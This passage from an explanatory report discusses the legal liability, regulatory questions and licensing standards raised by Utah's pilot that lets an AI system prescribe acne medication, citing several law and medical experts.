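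Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, which may require the Food and Drug Administration to review such a system as a medical device. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't settled whether a company is responsible for its AI's mistakes as a doctor would be. Utah's agreement with Nolla bars it from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. But a patient who sues will recover little if the company can't pay, and 600 subscriptions at $4.99 a month bring in only about $36,000 a year. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

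Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, says Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He and other experts don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but want standards comparable to those for doctors, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). A licence is a form of advance approval that covers the prescriber instead of each prescription. Licensing exams can deliberately include rare and dangerous conditions, while the first 100 people who want acne cream may not have any of them.
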